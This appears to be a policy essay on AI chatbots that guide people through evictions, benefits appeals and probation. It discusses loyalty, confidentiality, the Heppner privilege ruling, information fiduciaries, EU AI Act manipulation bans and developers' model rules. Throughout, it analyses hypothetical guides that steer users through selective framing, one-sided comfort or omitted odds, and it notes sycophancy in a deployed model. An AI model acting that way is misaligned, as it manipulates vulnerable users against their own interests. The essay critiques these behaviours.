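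Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed, mainly to help people change habits such as heavy drinking. The counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for changing, partly by choosing which of the client's remarks to repeat back. Miller and Rollnick consider this fine when the counsellor and the client both want the client to drink less. When the choice is the client's alone, such as whether to donate a kidney, they think the counsellor should stay neutral and give equal attention to the reasons for and against.

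The tenant's choice is of the second kind. Suppose she types, "I love this flat, but I can't face a judge." If the guide replies, "Facing a judge sounds frightening," she will probably say more about her fear. If it replies, "This flat means a lot to you," she will probably say more about the flat. Neither reply gives advice, but a guide that always chose the first would push her towards settling. A neutral guide would mention both feelings and ask about each.

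A guide can stay neutral about the person's choice and still be clear about the facts. Adler notes that a skilled case manager trained in motivational interviewing will drop the open-ended questions when someone needs to hear something more directly. The tenant is mistaken about her filing date, so the guide should tell her directly.

### Victim advocates

The closest human equivalent of a caring AI guide is probably the victim advocate, who helps someone harmed by a crime to deal with hospitals, police and courts. Campbell (2006), in *Rape Survivors' Experiences with the Legal and Medical Systems*, compared rape survivors who had an advocate's help with others who didn't. She interviewed 81 survivors at two large urban hospitals just before they went home. These are some of the results, as Oregon Department of Justice's *The Benefits of Utilizing an Advocate According to the Research* (2019)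 summarizes them:

| | With an advocate | Without an advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Police report made | 59% | 41% |
| Police asked about sexual history | 12% | 46% |
| Felt guilt afterwards | 59% | 86% |
| Felt depressed afterwards | 53% | 88% |
| Felt reluctant to seek further help | 61% | 89% |

Survivors with advocates also received more medical services, including emergency contraception and drugs to prevent sexually transmitted infections.

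These are large differences, but Campbell didn't assign advocates at random, so the two groups, or the care available to them, may have differed in other ways. The interviews also measured distress on the day, not months later. *What Really Happened?*, a related study, found significant agreement between survivors' accounts and those of doctors, nurses and police officers, so survivors' memories of what staff did are probably reliable.

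The reason survivors with advocates felt better is less clear. According to *Rape Victim Advocates Experiences With Law Enforcement in the Emergency Room*, advocates comfort survivors, but they also make sure that staff treat survivors fairly and follow the correct procedures. A survivor has less to be upset about if the police haven't questioned her about her sexual history. A chatbot could tell her which medicines to ask for, but a doctor would find it easier to ignore a chatbot than a person standing by the bed. Campbell's study therefore supports practical help from someone who is present more than it supports sympathetic words alone.

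*Victim Advocates* (2019), in which the Victims' Commissioner for England and Wales reviewed 24 studies, concludes that independence from criminal justice agencies is essential to an advocate's role. Some of the better studies lacked convincing comparison groups, however, and few followed victims for long. The Oregon summary helps to explain why independence matters. Alongside the figures on guilt and depression, it lists benefits mainly of interest to prosecutors. In one study, the odds that a victim would cooperate with the prosecution were more than three times higher if she had met staff from the victim assistance programme. A victim may want to cooperate, but she may also fear retaliation or want to avoid a trial, and an advocate whose employer measures success by convictions has a reason to persuade her to cooperate anyway.

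American advocates fall into two groups by employer. The National Crime Victim Law Institute's *Washington Advocacy Guide* (2023) explains that system-based advocates usually work for the police, a prosecutor or another government agency, while community-based advocates usually work for a non-profit. The employer affects who may learn what a survivor confides. Prosecutors must disclose certain information to the accused, and this duty extends to other government agencies. Praxis International, which trains advocates, warns that what a survivor tells a prosecutor's victim-witness specialist is not confidential and is likely to reach the defence, "and therefore the offender". Most community-based advocates need the survivor's permission to share what she tells them outside their agency.

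Whether a conversation with an advocate is legally protected can also depend on who employs the advocate. OCADSV's *Confidentiality Protections for Victims and Certified Advocates* explains that Oregon's advocate privilege doesn't cover programmes run by the police or district attorneys. *Tipping the Scales of Justice* (Kestler, 2025) compares system-based advocates to social workers, who do have confidentiality rules. Because the work is similar, a survivor who meets two equally kind people has no way to tell that only one of them can keep the conversation confidential.

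NCVLI's *Oregon Advocacy Guide* (2019) tells advocates to explain at the first meeting, or as early as possible, which kind of advocate they are and what they can keep private. A court's chatbot could do the same in its opening message: "This service belongs to the court. It also helps landlords, and court staff can read what you write."

### What the guide owes the tenant

A chatbot can't lose a licence or pay damages. *The Ethics of Humanlikeness in AI Therapy Chatbots*, in the Hastings Center Report, describes an "ethical gap" in therapy chatbots, which simulate a therapeutic relationship but can't meet its ethical requirements. MacKenzie similarly warns treatment courts that AI has "no duty of care". The duties below therefore belong to the deployer, which has to build and run the guide in line with them.

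Loyalty is the most basic of these duties. A loyal guide doesn't adjust its help to suit anyone else with an interest in the tenant's decision. It can be loyal to her without being hostile to the landlord. Suppose he improves his offer so that she still leaves but owes nothing. Contesting would now cost her $1,860 more on average than settling, so it would make sense only if her home was worth more than $4,650 to her, up from $1,650. A loyal guide would tell her how much better the new offer is, even if she was enjoying the fight.

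Loyalty also requires candour about bad news. The tenant is more likely to lose than to win, and she needs to know that before she decides. The guide could write, "This is hard news. On what you've told me, you would lose about six times out of ten. Here is what would happen next if you did." An auditor who searched the transcript for that figure would be satisfied even if it came after three paragraphs of encouragement, but a frightened reader could easily miss it there.

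The guide should also be candid about its own uncertainty. This example assumes the tenant has a 40% chance, but a real guide would have only a rough estimate, perhaps 30% to 50%. If her home is worth $5,000 to her, contesting is better on average anywhere in that range. If it is worth $2,000, contesting is better at 50% and worse at 30%, so the guide should admit that the figures don't show which choice is better and tell her what evidence would narrow the range.

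The guide should ask the tenant what she values before it suggests anything, because a tenant who has just read that most people settle may adjust her answers to fit. If she says she would pay about $3,000 to stay, contesting leaves her $540 better off on average (40% of $3,000, less the extra $660). The guide can then point out that contesting fits what she has told it, and remind her of the bill she would face if she lost. Whether a particular deployer may lawfully let its guide say this depends partly on rules against practising law without a licence.

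Asking about her circumstances also helps the guide avoid offering sympathy that overlooks the cause of her distress. Adler argues that AI tends to treat distress as a personal problem, when the cause may be unstable housing or lost benefits. He wants tools for people caught up in the justice system to raise housing, food, benefits and family separation at the start. If the tenant writes that she hasn't slept since the notice came, a breathing exercise might help her tonight, but she would still need help finding somewhere to live.

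The guide should hand over to a person when the tenant asks for one, when she seems to be in danger, or when she is about to do something she can't undo, such as signing the settlement. A useful handover takes account of time. For example, the guide might say, "The housing charity opens at nine on Thursday, and your offer runs until Friday." With her permission, the guide could also send the adviser a short summary. Victims of crime often complain about having to repeat their story to one agency after another, according to the Victims' Commissioner, and tenants probably dislike it just as much.

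Handing someone over in a crisis is more delicate, because the person may fear whoever arrives. Fortune (2025) describes a therapy app that lets users set up a "panic button" to call someone they trust, and nudges them towards a therapist if their mental health gets worse. It doesn't call the police when someone mentions self-harm. This leaves the user in control, but does little for someone who has nobody to call. Adler adds that people often turn to AI because they can't reach a human, so requiring human oversight for every tool could make the tools too expensive in the places that need them most. A guide with no human behind it can still tell people honestly which services are open and how long they take to answer.

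Finally, the guide should avoid making the tenant needlessly dependent on it. Asking ten questions in an evening is fine, but coming back every night for the same reassurance, or being unable to explain her own case without her phone, would be needless dependence. Once the guide has helped her write a short statement for the judge, it can let her practise saying it aloud. Advocates follow a similar principle and speak for a victim only when the situation doesn't allow her to speak.

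### What happens to the things she confides?

Confidentiality is the hardest duty to keep, because a court can order disclosure of what a deployer promised to keep private. Two legal protections might apply. Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential discussions with a lawyer out of evidence when their purpose is legal advice, and the work product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

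The first American ruling on how these protections apply to chatbots came in February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*. After learning that he was a target of a federal fraud investigation, Bradley Heppner used Anthropic's Claude to discuss the transactions under scrutiny and the legal strategies he might need, according to Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* (2026). FBI agents later searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither protection applied, according to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026). Heppner's lawyers had conceded that he made the documents without their direction. Paul, Weiss' *SDNY Court Considers Whether AI-Generated Documents Are Subject to Privilege Protections* explains that the judge based his decision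 partly on the fact that Heppner had shared information from his lawyers with a public AI tool.

The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) points out that the judge applied ordinary privilege rules and didn't hold that a client automatically gives up privilege by using AI. A client who uses AI because her lawyer told her to might have a stronger claim to privilege.

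Other courts have protected people's chats. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan applied the work product doctrine to the AI use of a litigant who was representing herself, as the tenant would be. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* treats the case as a companion to the New York ruling. *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?* (Gil, 2026), an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that a court in Texas also found ChatGPT consultations privileged in a commercial dispute. None of these rulings binds the state courts that hear evictions, so nobody can promise the tenant that her conversation will be protected.

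What the tenant says about her feelings may have even less protection than her legal questions. Work product covers preparation for a case, and "I've been drinking since the notice came" isn't obviously preparation. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognized a privilege for confidential conversations with licensed psychotherapists, including clinical social workers, because therapy depends on trust. A chatbot has no such licence, so a court could protect the legal question in the tenant's message but not what she wrote about her drinking.

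Eviction cases often move too quickly for lawyers to demand each other's documents, so the immediate risk to her may be small. It would be larger in a custody dispute or a benefits fraud investigation. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that a growing number of Americans have had their private chats revealed in court after police or opponents in civil cases requested them.

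People without lawyers can also get into trouble by sharing someone else's confidential information. In December 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Kansas ruled that Alan Tillman, who was defending himself against a trademark claim by Airbnb, had broken a court order on confidential documents. He had given an AI agent access to a folder of Airbnb's files without first certifying the safeguards that the order required (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive, and many people would have assumed the same. A guide should ask whether a court has restricted a person's documents before it opens them.

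The best way to protect the tenant's own secrets is to warn her early. The National Crime Victim Law Institute, in a newsletter for professionals who work with victims, argues that failing to explain the limits of confidentiality beforehand gives people "a false sense of security" and can harm them again when the information comes out. A long legal notice would probably go unread and might scare the tenant off. It is enough for the guide to say, "You don't need to tell me anything personal to get your filing date."

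The deployer can also keep less data. EPIC (2022), an American privacy organization, advised the Department of Justice that chatbots in the justice system should collect only the information they need, delete it once they have provided the service, and use it for nothing else. It cited Crisis Text Line, a non-profit that supports suicidal people by text and had licensed data from their conversations to a company building customer service software. But an auditor can't find out whether a guide has been steering tenants if every conversation has been deleted, so a deployer might keep a small sample with the identifying details removed.

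### Deployers with other obligations

Every deployer will find at least one of these duties hard. A court has to be fair to the landlord, so its guide can't be loyal to the tenant as her lawyer would be. The guide can be candid about deadlines and procedure, but if it declines to predict results, as Alaska's does, it won't tell her that she has a 40% chance of winning. A court therefore has an especially strong duty to refer her to someone who can advise her, and it should name that someone rather than just recommend "a lawyer".

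A benefits office is in a worse position, because in an appeal it is the claimant's opponent. Its guide may be accurate and polite, but we shouldn't expect it to look for weaknesses in the office's decision. The guide should start by telling claimants that the office made the decision they want to challenge, and give them contact details for an independent adviser. Otherwise its sympathy could easily become a way of calming them into accepting the decision.

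A charity can take the tenant's side, but it still has interests of its own. If two advisers have 200 tenants to help, every early settlement saves them time. A funder may also want a high rate of "resolved" cases. Under Model Rule 1.8(f), a lawyer may accept payment from someone other than the client only if the client gives informed consent, the payer doesn't interfere with the lawyer's judgement, and the client's information stays confidential. Charities and their funders could agree to the same terms for a guide.

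The company behind a general chatbot has no stake in a tenant's eviction, which is an advantage. But the landlord may be asking the same chatbot about the same case. A law firm ordinarily couldn't advise both of them. The chatbot can probably do so without harm if it gives each of them accurate help and nothing passes between the two conversations, though neither the tenant nor the landlord can check this. The company does have an interest in holding people's attention and, in some cases, selling advertising. If a removal firm paid to appear whenever a tenant mentioned moving out, the company would have a financial interest in settlements where the tenant leaves.

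These duties are hardest to meet in prisons and probation, the settings covered by the Center for Justice Innovation's October 2026 brief. Adler wrote it for the agencies that buy chatbots, the vendors that build them and the clinicians who already do this work. Adler's main concern is whether the person using a chatbot "can question what it tells them" and knows who else is listening, not whether a machine can understand someone as well as a person can.

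This is a good test because an outsider can apply it without settling what the machine understands. But knowing who is listening helps people only if they can then decide what to share. EPIC argues that people on probation "lack any capacity to consent" to a chatbot. That may be too sweeping, since someone might be happy to get appointment reminders. The claim is hard to dispute, though, when people must use an app to avoid going back to jail, and Adler thinks it is easy to imagine courts making AI-based treatment compulsory.

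A man on probation may also be able to question the app in theory but not in practice. To challenge its advice about his curfew, he needs someone outside the department to ask, and he needs to know that arguing won't count against him as defiance. A department could meet both halves of the test and still run an app that puts the department's interests first, so the test needs a third part about whose goals the app serves. Departments could also use one tool for appointments that reports to the officer and a separate one for support that doesn't, except in a narrow set of emergencies that people know about beforehand.

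Jones built the chatbot Nova for his father. The Marshall Project reports that he used to paste his father's questions into ChatGPT himself, until he realized that he was only "a pipe". Few deployers could have a better motive, but Jones's loyalty can't guarantee that users' messages stay private. Prison staff can usually read messages sent on tablets, and the most he can do is remind users of that before they type.

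### Should the law treat these companies as fiduciaries?

A fiduciary, such as a doctor, lawyer or trustee, must put another person's interests first because that person has to trust them. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in "Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment" (2016) that some digital companies should owe their users similar duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. People give these companies sensitive information because they need the service, and the companies invite their trust. The companies learn a great deal about their users, who learn little in return and can't check how the companies use what they know.

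Balkin also had a constitutional reason for treating companies as information fiduciaries. American companies often argue that limits on how they use information violate their freedom of speech. But a state can punish a lawyer for revealing a client's secrets, and this is not generally considered censorship. Balkin thought the same reasoning could protect rules for information fiduciaries.

The duties would depend on what the service leads people to expect, and most companies would owe less than a doctor does. In a 2016 Atlantic article, Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain gave the example of a mapping app that sends drivers past a pancake restaurant because the chain paid for it. An AI guide that asks a tenant about her money, her son and her fears invites far more trust than a mapping app, so by Balkin's reasoning its deployer should owe her more. Balkin extended the idea to AI in 2017 and placed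 the duties on the people and companies that use the system, not on the machine.

In "A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law" (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed that companies should not process data or design their products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Because this duty would cover design, an AI guide that had learned which phrases make tenants settle could breach it even if every phrase was true and no information leaked.

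Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen criticized Balkin's proposal in "A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries" (2019). They argued that the directors of a company such as Facebook already owe duties to its shareholders, who profit when users see more advertisements and give up more data. A doctor's income doesn't normally depend on working against her patients in this way. They argued that a duty to users strict enough to achieve much would destroy the company's business model. They also thought the duty was vague and hard to enforce. More broadly, they feared that it would make dominant companies look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from reducing those companies' power.

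Balkin replied in "The Fiduciary Model of Privacy" (2020) that directors owe shareholders only what they can deliver within the law. A company doesn't betray its investors by obeying pollution rules, and the same would be true of a duty to users. He accepted that some companies would have to change how they make money, and he thought lawmakers could also use competition law. In 2022, Richards and Hartzog addressed the charge of vagueness by proposing specific duties to back up the general one, including one about how companies influence people.

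Balkin's legal point about shareholders is convincing, but Khan and Pozen are right that incentives remain after the law changes. A company that profits from long conversations will tend to read its duties narrowly, and users will rarely know enough to complain.

The vagueness is a problem for AI guides too, because the tenant's best interests depend on how much she values her home. A workable duty would therefore regulate how the deployer treats her choice. It could forbid the deployer from setting hidden targets or taking payments from anyone who gains by her decision, and require the guide to ask about her priorities before recommending anything. An inspector could check whether the deployer complied without deciding whether she should have settled.

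Some deployers can't be fiduciaries. A probation officer who must report violations can't also promise to put the person on probation first, and the officer's app has the same conflict. The state could instead pay an independent body to run the guide, much as it pays public defenders, who owe their loyalty to the people it prosecutes. Public defenders also show the weakness of this arrangement, since the government sets their budgets and many have far more clients than they can properly help.

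## What do laws and developers' own rules forbid?

Balkin's idea of information fiduciaries is still mostly a proposal, but some existing laws limit how an AI system may influence the people who use it. The broadest, the European Union's AI Act, has banned some kinds of manipulation by AI since February 2025, whether the deployer is a company, a charity or a court. Several American states and China have written rules for chatbots that act as companions or therapists. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published rules for their own models.

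### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act applies only when a case has all of these elements, and each has to lead to the next:

- **Technique.** The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- **Distortion of behaviour.** The technique aims to make people decide differently, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
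- **Significant harm.** The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether to fine its public bodies, so a benefits office might pay nothing.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain the elements of the prohibitions and give examples. Its announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), notes that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has final authority on how to interpret the Act.

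The Commission reads "purposefully" more loosely than the word suggests. In its view, a system can break the ban even if nobody meant it to manipulate people, for example because training on people's approval has taught it manipulative habits. In practice, this avoids the philosophical dispute about whether software can have intentions. Merely incidental manipulation is exempt if the company behind the system took suitable precautions. However, the Court of Justice might read the word more strictly, and the Commission wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

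A chatbot that gets a fact wrong usually isn't deceptive in this sense if its provider has warned users about mistakes and built in safeguards. That excuse is weaker in sensitive settings, and the guidelines give health, education and elections as examples. A wrong filing date in an eviction case could do just as much damage, though the guidelines don't list eviction.

The distortion has to be substantial. The Commission says an informed decision requires understanding the options and the risks and benefits of each. Regulators normally consider how the technique would affect an average member of the group it reaches, but they can look at a particular person if the manipulation is highly personalized. They have to prove only that the technique is likely to change someone's mind, not that it already has. If a deployer tested several wordings and kept the one that produced the most settlements,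 those test results would be good evidence against it.

Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Losing a home would normally count, but the tenant had a 60% chance of losing hers anyway. Suppose a deceptive guide persuades 50 tenants in her position to settle when they would otherwise have contested. On average, 20 of them would have kept their homes had they contested. Nobody could identify those 20, but a regulator shouldn't need to identify them, because the ban covers harm that is reasonably likely.

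If the tenant lived in the EU, the four test sentences might fare like this:

| | Banned technique? | Substantial distortion? |
|---|---|---|
| "It makes sense to be scared..." | No | No |
| "Most people feel relief..." | Probably, because it misleads | Possibly |
| "Judges get annoyed..." | Yes, because it deceives | Probably |
| "I would hate to see you..." | Arguably | Doubtful on its own |

The first sentence is what the Commission calls lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as long as it is open and accurate. The sentence about relief is true, but the Commission, drawing on EU consumer law, notes that accurate information can still mislead because of how it is presented. Whether that sentence substantially distorts the tenant's decision would depend on what else the guide told her. If the guide had also given her the odds and the likely bills, a regulator might conclude that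 she could still make an informed choice.

"I would hate to see you go through a hearing" is the hardest to classify. The ban can cover influence that people notice but can't resist, and most people could probably resist this sentence if they heard it once. If the guide repeated it whenever she leaned towards choosing the hearing, the case against the deployer would be much stronger.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the threshold for breaking these bans is high and partly subjective. In one of the Commission's examples of what falls below it, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. The Commission thinks this is unlikely to cause significant harm because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit is greater. That may be right about smoking, but the harm test works well only when people agree on what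 counts as a good result. A deployer that sincerely believed tenants were better off avoiding the stress of court could use the same reasoning, which is close to the paternalism that Petrila criticized in therapeutic jurisprudence.

Other EU laws fill some of the gap. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading and aggressive practices without requiring significant harm, but it covers only businesses dealing with consumers, so it wouldn't normally apply to a court. EU data protection law does apply to public bodies and requires them to use personal data fairly. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that European data protection authorities consider manipulative design a breach of that duty when it leads people to make decisions that weaken the protection of their data. That would help the tenant more if a guide coaxed her into revealing her debts than if it coaxed her into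 settling.

### Who counts as vulnerable?

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems from exploiting people's vulnerabilities in a way that distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Proving a violation doesn't require showing that the system appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, but the vulnerability must come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

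The Commission explains that a specific situation means something like a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group, so fear doesn't qualify by itself. Extreme poverty is an example, and temporary unemployment, over-indebtedness and migration status may also count. Loneliness and grievances don't count, because anyone can experience them. The tenant might therefore be protected because of serious debt, but not because of fear. A wealthy widow asking about probate would probably have no protection under this article, however distraught she was, unless her age made her vulnerable. A prisoner has a strong argument that imprisonment is a specific social situation, though the guidelines don't settle it.

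This is an odd result for AI systems that guide people through institutions, because the feelings that make people easiest to steer are often temporary and have little to do with income. Article 5(1)(a) partly fills the gap because it can cover the exploitation of any weakness, but the regulator then has to prove that the person's ability to decide was appreciably impaired.

### Harm that builds up slowly

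Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that the Act will probably miss emotional harm that builds slowly. For example, a chatbot might reinforce someone's low mood over weeks or months through conversations that each seem insignificant. He is mainly concerned with therapeutic chatbots that look or sound human, which people may come to trust like a confidant. In one of his examples, a chatbot gave weight-loss advice to a user with an eating disorder.

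Krook also doubts that telling people they are talking to AI does much good. He cites a study in which some people still took a chatbot for a human after it had identified itself, and he argues that labels may even increase trust. People who know they are talking to a machine can still become attached to it.

The Act can cover harm that builds slowly. The Commission's guidelines recognize that psychological harm can accumulate without being obvious at first, and they tell regulators to consider cumulative effects. They also say that the ban applies regardless of when the harm appears. One of their examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and so may contribute to suicidal behaviour.

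Such harm is hard to prove. Kirk and colleagues needed a controlled trial to show that relationship-seeking AI left people slightly sadder after conversations. A regulator investigating one user's decline would have to separate the chatbot's influence from the effects of a divorce, an illness or the eviction itself. The guidelines exclude harm from outside factors that the provider couldn't reasonably foresee, so a company would have many grounds to dispute responsibility. Krook's worry is therefore most convincing about enforcement, and it matters most for people who use the same system for months, such as someone on probation. By contrast, a guide could talk the tenant into signing in a single evening, which is easier to investigate if a transcript survives.

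### Which EU duties apply in December 2026?

The AI Act also has rules for systems that aren't banned, and the EU has postponed many of them. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reasons: technical standards were late, and member states were slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* dates the regulation's entry into force to 27 July 2026. The timetable is now as follows:

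| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to make sure people know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for uses listed in Annex III, including decisions about benefits | 2 December 2027 |
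| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The dates for the high-risk rules come from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the date for the new bans.

The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI already covers an institution's guide. It falls on the provider, the body that develops the system or has it developed, and doesn't apply where the fact is obvious. The European Commission approved its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) in July. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, the guidelines warn that users who are distressed or at risk of becoming attached may need reminders as well as a notice at the start of a conversation.

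The tenant learns from this that her adviser is a machine, but not that its deployer wants her to settle, which is what she most needs to know.

High-risk systems face heavier duties, such as managing risks, keeping records and providing human oversight. Whether a guide belongs in this category depends on what its provider intends it to do:

- **A benefits office's guide.** Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains. A guide that only describes how to appeal probably falls outside, but one whose assessment helps the office decide a claim falls inside.

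- **A court's guide.** Annex III covers AI that helps judges research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a case. A chatbot that tells litigants which form to file doesn't do that.
- **A guide that detects emotions.** A system that infers distress from someone's voice or face counts as high-risk. One that reads distress in typed words doesn't, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition depends on biometric data.

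The Commission's guidelines on this category are still a draft. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* reports that the draft leaves out of the category any chatbot that gives only neutral facts about voting or refuses to give voting advice. By the same reasoning, a court chatbot like Alaska's would also be left out. That seems sensible for a chatbot that only gives general information, but a guide can influence whether someone appeals without ever assessing her claim.

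### Companion and therapy laws in America and China

American states have mostly regulated chatbots that people treat as friends or therapists. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures for human-like AI services, addressing some of the same concerns.

| Law | Main rules | Would a court or benefits guide fall inside? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law (in force November 2025) | Remind users that they aren't talking to a human, at least every three hours; have a procedure for suicidal users | Probably not, because the law covers systems that simulate a lasting relationship |
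| California's SB 243 (in force January 2026) | Disclose AI where users might be misled; have a procedure for suicidal users; extra protection for minors | Probably not, unless it can sustain a relationship and meet social needs |
| Illinois's therapy law (in force August 2025) | Only licensed professionals may offer therapy, and AI may not conduct it for them | Only if it offers therapy |
| Utah's HB 452 (in force May 2025) | Mental health chatbots must disclose AI and label advertising, and may not choose adverts from what users type | Only if people would reasonably take it for a therapist |
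| China's draft measures (December 2025) | No emotional manipulation, and no emotional traps that lead users into unreasonable decisions; reminders after two hours of continuous use | Possibly, if it simulates a personality and interacts emotionally |

The American laws would do little for the tenant. They might protect her more if she used a general chatbot like ChatGPT instead of the court's, since ChatGPT can arguably sustain a relationship with its users and meet their social needs. Even then, the rules mostly concern suicide, minors and telling users that they are talking to a machine. None of them deals with a chatbot that nudges an adult towards a settlement.

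Illinois's law could make deployers too cautious. Offering to treat the tenant's panic attacks would be therapy, but telling her that hearings are stressful and asking whether it would help to go through the judge's questions isn't. A deployer that doesn't understand the difference might remove all kindness from its guide to be safe.

The Chinese draft comes closest to addressing the problem, because it covers decisions that result from emotional manipulation and doesn't explicitly require significant harm. But a regulator would have to determine which decisions are unreasonable. The same settlement can suit one tenant and not another, so the outcome alone can't show whether the guide manipulated the tenant.

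### What could family law add?

Huntington, in *AI Companions and Family Law*, thinks lawmakers should borrow from family law, which already governs close relationships. She accepts that a chatbot doesn't love its users back, but they experience the relationship as real and become vulnerable through it. Family law supports good relationships and steps in when they become abusive or neglectful. It also sometimes has to correct an imbalance of power, and Huntington sees a similar one between technology companies and their users.

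She also notes that states require human therapists to have expertise and a licence, while companies have been able to market therapy chatbots without a similar check. She expected state laws to be easier to pass than federal ones, and protections for children to attract wider support than protections for adults. The laws in New York, California and Illinois fit that prediction fairly well.

Her approach suits a prisoner who talks to the same chatbot every night better than it suits the tenant, who has no relationship with her guide to protect. De Freitas and colleagues found that some emotional tactics work within minutes, so a law that applies only once a user is attached would come too late to stop them. The point about power applies more easily to the tenant, because from the first message she depends on the guide for facts she can't check.

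### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Developers' own rules cover some conduct that the law does not. Anthropic published a constitution for its general-access Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revises often. This comparison uses its late 2025 versions.

Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to appeal to feelings only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses, and it counts creating a false impression through selective framing as deception. "Most people feel relief once they sign" would break that rule, even though it is true. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits its models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and lists selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as ways of steering. The phrase "of their own" leaves some doubt about whether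 the rule covers a deployer's agenda.

Anthropic and OpenAI take similar positions on reliance. Anthropic accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. Claude may give emotional support, but should show that it cares about the person having other support as well. OpenAI wants its models to support people's ties to the wider world and not encourage isolation or emotional dependence. Under either company's rule, the tenant could still ask ten questions in an evening.

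The most important rules for an institutional guide concern instructions from the deployer. Anthropic lets deployers restrict what Claude does but not turn it against its users. Whatever the deployer says, Claude should tell people what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and it should not manipulate them through false urgency or threats. In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a magazine publisher tells the assistant not to process cancellations and to steer customers towards special offers. The assistant may mention an offer, but if the customer still wants to cancel, it should tell her where to do so.

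A housing guide that followed either set of rules could mention the landlord's offer but shouldn't leave the tenant without a way to find help contesting the case. This also matters for public services, since the British government builds GOV.UK Chat on Claude.

These are the companies' own commitments, so the companies can rewrite them, and the tenant generally can't sue if a chatbot breaks them. A written rule also doesn't guarantee the behaviour, since Claude is still sometimes sycophantic even though Anthropic trains against it.

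### Comfort that is true but one-sided

Suppose a benefits office refuses a claim worth $3,000, and 40% of appeals against such refusals succeed. The claimant tells the office's AI guide that she is exhausted. It replies gently that appeals can take months, that many people find them draining, and that she can make a new claim if her circumstances change. It also tells her accurately where to find the appeal form, but never mentions how often appeals succeed.

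If an appeal would cost her $200 in time and strain, giving up loses her $1,000 on average (40% of $3,000, less $200).

This would be hard to stop under any of the rules above. An EU regulator could argue that the omission was misleading, but would have to show that it substantially impaired the claimant's judgement and caused significant harm. The American companion laws don't cover the guide. American consumer law recognizes deception by omission, but it mainly applies to businesses, not government agencies. Public bodies often have to tell people that they can appeal, and this guide did tell the claimant.

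Figueroa wants a firm legal line between commercial and non-commercial conversation, partly because undisclosed advertising that looks trivial in one chat can do a lot of damage across millions. He also points out that new laws on companion chatbots tend to overlook such advertising. His proposal would cover a removal firm that paid to appear in the tenant's conversation, but not the benefits office, which sells nothing and saves money when people don't appeal.

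The developers' rules come closer, because both treat selective emphasis as a problem. But deployers may limit what a guide discusses for ordinary reasons, and an instruction such as "do not discuss the outcomes of appeals" looks like caution about legal advice. A model that followed it would tell the claimant that it couldn't discuss her chances if she asked about them, but a tired person who has just heard that appeals are draining may not think to ask.

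## How can care be told from manipulation in a working system?

Nobody would spot the benefits office's omission by reading one transcript, because everything the guide wrote was kind and true. To find it, someone has to send the guide many messages, compare what it tells calm people with what it tells exhausted ones, and ideally learn what people did afterwards. Courts have only begun to test their guides, mostly for accuracy.

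### Alaska's probate chatbot

The Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) should have taken three months to build. The Alaska courts developed it with LawDroid, a legal technology company, using a grant from the National Center for State Courts. *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) described it as in its final testing phase in February 2025. It launched 11 months later, in January 2026.

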